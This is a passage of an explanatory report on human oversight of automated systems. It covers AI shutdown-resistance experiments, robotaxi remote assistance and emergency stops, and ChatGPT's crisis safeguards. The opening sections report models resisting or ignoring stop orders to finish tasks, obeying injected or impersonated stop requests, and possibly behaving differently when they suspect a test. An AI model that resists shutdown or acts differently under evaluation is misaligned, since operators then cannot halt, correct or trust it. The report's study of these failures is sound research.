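Anthropic's published constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude may object openly but may not resist by deception or sabotage. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars its models from making it a goal in itself to evade shutdown. That rule alone wouldn't cover a model that keeps running only to finish its task, so the model's other duties, such as following instructions, must cover that case. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown. The company had not yet used the draft in training, so test results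 can't yet show whether it works.

All three companies want something like Carey's built-in rule, but training produces only a tendency to follow it.

### When instructions conflict

Some models interfered with a shutdown in experiments, including one that drew attention to Anthropic's system card (its technical report) for Claude 4 in 2025.

A large study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) shows how much the wording of a test affects whether models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message added that this applied even if the model couldn't finish the problems,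 Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said the instruction took priority over everything else.

The original prompt contained a conflict, because it gave the models a task to finish but did not clearly order them to let the shutdown interrupt it. A model that kept solving problems may have prioritized the task without placing any value on its own survival. Researchers at Google DeepMind supported this reading when they told three leading models exactly how to comply and the models stopped resisting.

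Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the resistance, since Grok 4 often resisted even after the clarification. Perez also reports that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's message. Resistance is a problem for an operator who needs to halt a system, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding but may do little about a model that interprets the order correctly but prioritizes the task.

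### Who is asking?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more ordinary situations. The researchers took records of agents at work on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what each model did next. They used 150 tasks, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each record, which made 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

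The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions).

The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or database result that the agent read. Stopping counted as an error in that last test. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2.

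| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

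Gemini accepted shutdown more readily than Fable 5, but the check showed that it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, while Fable 5 ignored all but one. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be resistance to prompt injection, which developers deliberately train for. Obeying everyone can also be dangerous. Perez describes a real case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

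With the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on these tasks fell from 23% to zero. The signature may not explain the whole drop, since the models also received instructions that named the trusted operator and a reminder in each request. Even with the check, about 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The reasons models gave varied. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious, though few of those models had used the signature check. In 14% of the failures on the software repairs, the model remarked that the work was nearly finished. When Kimi was warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and then ordered to stop, it hurried to apply its fix. These explanations don't prove what caused the failures, and in about half of the failures on the software repairs, the model gave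 no explanation.

Some failures may be cases of choosing the wrong command. In 18.5% of failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. A raw failure rate counts these cases together with outright refusals. The difference will matter more if sabotaging a shutdown becomes a legal category of incident, as one bill proposes.

### When the model suspects a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and this could bias the results in either direction. A model might stop when told to because it predicts that the testers want it to, but ignore the same instruction in real work. It might also treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction and play the dramatic role, which would make the danger look greater than it is.

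More realistic tests reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise the tests built from real developers' sessions than those built from benchmarks. However, the models were only continuing someone else's recorded work, and on the two benchmarks their commands never ran. Perez cites another benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which models misbehaved about 16% of the time when the motive was to resist shutdown, one of the lowest rates for any motive tested. Some experiments with engineered threats had produced rates of 79% to 97%.

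These figures all come from tests, and nobody has measured the failure rate in real use. Four of the seven models never failed in 3,000 tests each on SWE-chat. If those tests had been independent, one could be 95% confident that each model's failure rate was below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions and six wordings, and each of the four models failed on at least one of the two benchmarks, at rates of up to 1.1%. Other models varied much more between kinds of task. Qwen failed in 0.9% of the software repairs and 11.7% of the command-line tasks, so a company that had tested it only on repairs would have greatly underestimated its failure rate at the command line.

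## Driverless taxis: remote help and safe stops

Unlike a language model, a driverless taxi that is ordered to shut down has to come to rest somewhere, which may be in a traffic lane, at a junction or on the route of a fire engine. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi firm in the United States. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Nobody sits behind the wheel, so when a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it needs remote help.

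### Asking for advice

A driverless taxi might stop behind a delivery van because its software can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at images from its cameras and answers. The software can use or reject the answer, and the car does all the steering and braking itself. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants don't watch cars continuously and respond only when a car requests information. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, which summarises a letter from Waymo to Senator Ed Markey, reports that the software resolves most requests before a person responds.

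A car that can reject remote advice protects its passengers from obvious mistakes, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. It is less likely to catch subtle mistakes, because it requests help in situations that its own software can't assess reliably.

Remote driving differs from remote assistance. California's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles rules, defines a remote driver as someone outside the car who does some or all of the driving in real time, including braking and steering. Delay matters much more to a remote driver than to an assistant. Waymo reports that a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 65 miles an hour, a car would travel about 7 metres in the 250 milliseconds it took for its view of the road to reach a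 driver abroad, and another 7 before the driver's command to brake arrived. The same half-second delay makes little difference when a car is standing still and waiting for advice.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its cars, at up to 10 miles an hour, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Tesla calls this a last resort that lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo's staff can only prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles an hour, and they don't control it directly.

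About 70 Waymo remote assistants were on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car.

Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the Office of Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and none disclosed how often humans intervene. Waymo's figures of 150 and 250 milliseconds measure only the connection delay, so they don't include the time a car may wait for a free worker.

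### When pulling over does the harm

The industry calls a safe state on the road a "minimal risk condition". California defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

The best way for a driverless taxi to stop safely depends on what has gone wrong. Stopping in the lane is quick and relies little on the sensors, but another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The side of the road is usually safer, but the car has to keep driving to get there, perhaps with a damaged sensor. The California DMV requires companies to describe how their cars will come to a controlled stop and, where practicable, move a safe distance away from traffic.

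On October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco severely injured a pedestrian by moving out of traffic after a collision. A human driver had hit the woman and thrown her into the path of the car, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In a recall notice that November, Cruise explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to leave the lane when it should have stayed where it was.

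The car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was, because its software had misclassified the crash. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. Sensors and software are most likely to make such errors in a crash. Cruise changed its software so that cars would stay stationary after a collision of this kind.

Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the California Assembly, the company has since lost its permits for commercial service and for testing without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

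A car that stays still until a person has looked at the scene would avoid this accident, but it needs a person to be free. Two years later, many cars in the same city needed a person at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights at major intersections across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

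Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. IoT Insider reports that Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

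An example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Its numbers are invented because Waymo doesn't publish its request rates. Suppose 400 cars share eight remote workers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help every 100 minutes, so the workers receive four requests a minute, half as many as they can answer. About 6% of requests wait for a free worker, and the average wait across all requests is about a second.

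When the lights go out, each moving car requests help every 20 minutes, so the 400 cars at first make 20 requests a minute. The workers still answer eight a minute, so the number of stopped cars initially grows by 12 a minute. Growth then slows because stopped cars make no new requests. If *w* cars are stopped, the rest make (400 − *w*)/20 requests a minute, and the backlog stops growing when this equals eight, at *w* = 240.

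| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| How often each moving car asks for help | Every 100 minutes | Every 20 minutes |
| Requests per minute at the start | 4 | 20 |
| Requests the staff can answer per minute | 8 | 8 |
| Cars stopped once the numbers settle | About 4 | About 240 |
| Time from request to answer | About 1 minute | About 30 minutes |

After 20 minutes about 150 cars would be stopped, and after an hour nearly 230.

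Eight workers looked like plenty, twice as many as an ordinary day required. That margin is enough when cars run into trouble for unrelated reasons, because their requests are spread out. If unrelated requests average four a minute, a minute with 20 or more would occur about once in 190 years. In a power cut, every car in the area meets the same problem, so requests reach that rate almost immediately and stay there for hours.

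The company in this example could hire more people. With 16 workers, the number of stopped cars would settle at about 80 and the wait at five minutes. Keeping up would take at least 20 workers, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Changing the software is cheaper. If each car requested help only every 80 minutes during a power cut, the fleet would make five requests a minute, and the original eight workers could cope. Waymo took this approach afterwards. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo began sending its cars an update that gives them more information about regional power cuts. The drawback is that cars that request help less often will also cross some junctions where a person would have told them to wait.

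Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis in the real jam were blocking others. This made the jam harder to clear, and the calculation leaves it out. Answering requests in the order they arrive doesn't help if the first car can't move until the fifth one does. Workers who deal with each car separately may not see that the two are connected.

During the blackout, Waymo told its whole fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This made sense because a car parked at the kerb obstructs far less than one waiting in a junction. The episode also shows a limit of the minimal risk condition, which California defines for one vehicle and in terms of crashes. A hundred cars waiting at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on can block the streets that ambulances need, even though each car may be in little danger.

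### Onto closed freeways

The cars requested help too often at a dark traffic light. Another weakness of remote assistance is that a car won't request help if its software doesn't recognise a problem.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, deliberately holding back the vehicles behind them, when a Waymo car tried to pass. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

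The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the ban covers commercial rides and driverless testing, but Waymo can still test there with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

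Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and emphasised that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo's record supports the DMV's description. The company had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 over a recall related to construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. After it resumed the rides later in the year, its cars entered work zones again.

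The lack of injuries on Route 101 is weak evidence that the cars were safe there. If one incursion in 20 injured somebody, there would still be about an 86% chance that three in a row injured nobody. People work on foot in these closures because they expect no traffic.

In a recall of driverless-car software, the company usually installs a new version across its fleet, much as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. The May recall shows how hard it is to know whether the new version works. The DMV now wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo would need about as many tests as the same arithmetic requires for a filter. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, it would need them to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one, and the closures would have to resemble those the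 cars meet later.

### What officials can order

California could bar Waymo from just the freeways because it had rewritten its rules earlier in the year. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, and the emergency requirements for taxis took effect on July 1. The main powers come from the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

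| Who | What they can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers | Speak to a remote worker who knows the car's situation, by telephone or through the car | Within 30 seconds |
| The same officials | Have the car immobilised or moved, or move it themselves | No fixed deadline |
| The same officials | Send an emergency message naming an area that cars must leave or avoid | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |
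| The DMV | Limit the number of cars, area, type of road, weather or hours, or require a person in the car | At once if there is an imminent hazard |
| The DMV | Suspend or revoke the permit | After 30 days' notice, or at once in serious cases |

KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes the two-minute rule as a deadline for clearing vehicles from the area. The regulation only requires the company to send the instruction within that time. A car stuck in traffic could take much longer to leave, and many junctions were jammed during the power cut.

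The 30-second rule could run into the same trouble as the remote assistants did. A company can easily answer one police officer in half a minute, but in a citywide emergency, dozens of officers may call about different junctions while the cars are sending their own requests. If the same workers handle both, some officers or cars will have to wait. Keeping separate staff for emergency calls would avoid this, but would leave fewer people to help the cars.

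Legally, an "imminent hazard" is an operating condition that makes a severe injury substantially likely unless the DMV acts before it finishes investigating. The DMV can therefore act on incomplete evidence, and an imminent hazard was the ground for the freeway bar. The DMV can also immediately suspend cars that have an open federal recall affecting their driving software. For less urgent problems, police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must report incidents to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases.

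A company can ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To get it lifted, the company submits data describing how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. The DMV still decides how much evidence is enough, and it has given no date for finishing its review of Waymo.

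### How safe the cars are on average

In September 2026 Waymo published figures for its 271 million driverless miles through June. It reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

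Waymo knows its own crashes and mileage, but it has to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. It bases this estimate on police crash records and traffic data for the areas where it operates. The choice of roads affects the estimate because a mile in a dense city centre is more dangerous than a mile on an empty suburban road. Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't report minor ones. Waymo therefore adjusts the human figure upwards, and the size of that adjustment affects the comparison.

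An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found a similar pattern over about 50 million miles. Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. This difficulty is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it probably can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo would have had to overestimate the human rate of injury crashes more than fivefold for its advantage to disappear.

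The average does matter when officials decide how much of a service to stop. If California had halted the whole service in November, some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, and on these figures more people would have been hurt. Barring the cars only from freeways avoided most of that harm. The average is a poor guide to the risk on freeways, though, because city streets probably account for most of the 271 million miles. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and paused them for part of 2026.

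The average also doesn't measure the kind of harm the power cut caused. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour without touching anybody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, even if a patient dies because an ambulance couldn't get through.

Even when a shared failure causes crashes, it may barely change the average. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drives about 208 million miles a year. At the rates above, it would have about 142 injury crashes a year, compared with about 790 for human drivers. Suppose a fault in every car's software caused 100 extra injury crashes on one day every five years. That would add an average of 20 a year and shrink Waymo's advantage only from 82% to 79%. But 100 injury crashes in one day might be more than a city's ambulances could handle.

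The fault might also be missing from the record so far. If such days came at random once every five years on average, any two-year period would have about a 67% chance of containing none. Driving more ordinary miles does little to reveal the fault, because all the cars run similar software and a citywide power cut tests them all at once. The number of tests is therefore closer to the number of power cuts than to the number of miles driven.

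Companies can simulate some emergencies themselves. In its rules, California asks them to describe how they test their incident response plans, and suggests simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. A useful simulation of a power cut would combine hundreds of dark traffic lights, requests for help from every car, and police calls about blocked junctions, all at once and with only the usual number of remote workers on duty.

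## Chatbots and users in danger

When a user tells a chatbot that they want to die or to kill other people, usually no one else is in the conversation, so software has to recognise the danger, change what the chatbot writes, and decide when a person should review the conversation.

Unlike correctly blocking a question about chemical weapons, ending a conversation with a user in crisis could leave someone worse off, because the user may have nobody else to talk to that night. OpenAI therefore mostly tries to redirect ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, and blocks individual replies rather than the whole exchange.

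### From a worrying message to a person

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy and offer help, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The models give American users the number for the 988 crisis line and British users the number for the Samaritans. Classifiers check their replies and block any that break the rules, with stricter protection for minors and for people who haven't logged in.

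OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It announced this change in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The switch is meant to produce a more careful reply, unlike Anthropic's switch to a weaker model.

People become involved only if the software detects something more serious, and what they can do depends on who is in danger.

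| Step | Who or what decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply and crisis line | The model, as OpenAI trained it | The user sees where to get help |
| Blocked reply or change of model | Classifiers and other software | The conversation continues differently |
| Alert to a parent | Software flags the case and trained reviewers assess it | The parent of a linked teenage account gets a short notice |
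| Alert to a trusted contact | Software flags the case and trained reviewers decide | A person whom the adult user chose gets a short notice |
| Ban for planning violence | OpenAI's reviewers | The user loses access but can appeal |
| Referral to police | OpenAI, after a deeper investigation, with expert advice in hard cases | Police receive information about the user |

The last two steps are for threats to others. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

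The newest step is an alert system for adult users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI then has reviewers look at the case and aims to finish within an hour. Any notice sent to the contact says that self-harm came up in a worrying way but doesn't include any of the conversation.

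This design leaves users in control, which limits whom it can protect. Someone with no close friends may have nobody to name, and a user can remove the contact at any time. The warning may lead some users to close the chat or choose their words more carefully. A one-hour review is fast for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but it may be too slow for a person in immediate danger.

### How many people, and how much better the replies became

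In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of danger and how much the model's replies had improved.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
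| Drop in unsatisfactory replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Drop in undesired replies as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited by Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University. That makes about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, though some people belong to both groups. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, about 1.35 million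 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly. Such conversations are rare, so false alarms can inflate the count. The count may also miss users who only hint at suicide.

The reductions are harder to interpret because they are relative. A 65% drop could mean that unsatisfactory replies fell from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%. The automated scores don't show the actual rates, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

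The clinicians also saw less improvement than you would expect from the other figures. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version then cut the remainder by 65%, it should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms. Part of the gap may be because they graded unusually difficult conversations, and part may come from the grading itself.

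### What disagreement among clinicians does to a score

When two clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians were about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

If every reply has a correct verdict and each clinician independently reaches it with probability *q*, two clinicians agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Under this assumption, agreement of 71% to 77% implies that *q* is between about 0.82 and 0.87.

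At 0.85, a clinician would reject 15% of the good replies and accept 15% of the bad ones. If a model's true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a drop of only 49%. Random disagreement can hide part of a real improvement, and it would make a flawless model appear to fail 15% of the time.

Some disagreements between clinicians come from different views of good care, not careless mistakes. One psychiatrist might want every reply to include a crisis line, while another might think that repeating the number makes a frightened person feel dismissed. Adding graders would average out the mistakes but wouldn't settle this dispute. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of the replies, an automated grader must contradict one of them each time, so on average it will disagree with an individual clinician on at least one reply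 in eight. OpenAI's automated scores of 91% to 97% measure how well the model follows the company's written guides, and a particular clinician might approve of fewer replies.

OpenAI chose the test conversations and wrote the standards for all of these measurements. In a more independent test in 2025, McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation put 30 questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The chatbots matched the clinicians' judgement on the safest and most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those in between. The study tested versions older than OpenAI's October update, and it used single questions, so it couldn't detect a problem that develops over hundreds of messages.

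### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. This is likely because the model bases each reply on the entire conversation so far, and a long history can outweigh behavior it learned mainly from shorter conversations.

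Long conversations would be riskier than short ones even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply had a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 2% chance of containing a harmful one. With 1,000 replies, the chance would be about 63%. A chatbot can therefore do well on tests of single replies and still regularly give harmful replies to its heaviest users.

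OpenAI changed its tests accordingly. In October 2025 it built a set of long conversations from realistic scenarios likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. By February 2026 it was simulating extended conversations about mental health. In May it published results for cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually or only across several separate chats.

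A user might write about despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. To connect the two, OpenAI has a separate model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult later. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these gains:

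| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These gains are also relative. If safe replies in long conversations about suicide rose by half, the earlier system gave them at most two-thirds of the time, because no score can exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% that OpenAI had reported seven months earlier. The figures could both be correct, because the scenarios were different, but neither measures reliability in long conversations in general.

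The summaries may also contain errors. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An omission could hide a warning sign, much as a summary apparently left out Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. A false note could make ChatGPT treat a crime novelist as a potential attacker in later chats. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences with and without the summaries.

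### The death of Adam Raine

OpenAI published its August statement on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued it over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Edelson (2026), one of the law firms representing the family.

The Raines accuse ChatGPT of coaching their son to kill himself. They are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that OpenAI had technology for blocking users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The family also alleges that the company rushed out GPT-4o over its own safety team's objections, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents them. (The flattering update to GPT-4o that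 OpenAI rolled back came out two weeks after Adam's death.)

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November filing in which the company argued that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he began using it.

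OpenAI's count doesn't by itself refute the allegations, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give harmful replies in between. If the count is right, the software repeatedly recognised that Adam was in danger, which suggests that detection wasn't the main failure. But ChatGPT had no way to alert a parent until OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. It is impossible to know whether an alert would have saved him, and the court will have to decide what part ChatGPT's replies played in his death.

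That decision may take years. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the case with others against OpenAI so that one court can handle their shared evidence and legal questions. There were 13 cases at that point, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the court approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

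### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers examined the conversations, which raised concerns about possible violence, and OpenAI then banned the account. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company considered telling the police but decided against it. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in the town. The Standard reports eight dead and 27 injured.

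OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The threshold for a ban was lower. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, so the case fell between the two thresholds.

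OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases. Under these criteria, it would have referred the account. O'Leary dates the work on them to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, a review of banned accounts might have found this one, though new thresholds usually apply only to new cases unless somebody decides to reopen old ones.

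The ban also failed, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return didn't detect it. The company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. It promised Canada better detection of returning users, a direct contact for the police, and periodic checks on the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province's central allegation is that the review team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the national police, "could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and their families,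 arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia.

If the allegation is true, the software and the reviewers both worked as intended, and the people with the authority to act failed. More flexible criteria would then be only a partial remedy, because managers could still overrule reviewers. The conversations would help to show how clear the warning was. OpenAI refused to give them to the province, but an American journalist published some of them that month. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports the federal government's reaction. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

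### The case against reporting more people

People discuss violence with ChatGPT for many reasons, such as writing thrillers, asking about the news, and venting anger they will never act on. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so a system that wrongly reported one in a million each week would send the police to about 47,000 innocent people a year. OpenAI has argued that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person. A visit could also put someone with a mental illness at risk, and users who expect one may stop confiding in the chatbot, which then can't direct them to help.

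These are strong reasons not to let software call the police by itself. They are weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where human reviewers had already read the conversations and found them serious enough for a ban. Relaxing the criteria for referral at that last stage affects few cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) confirms that only a limited subset reaches the in-depth investigation that precedes a referral.

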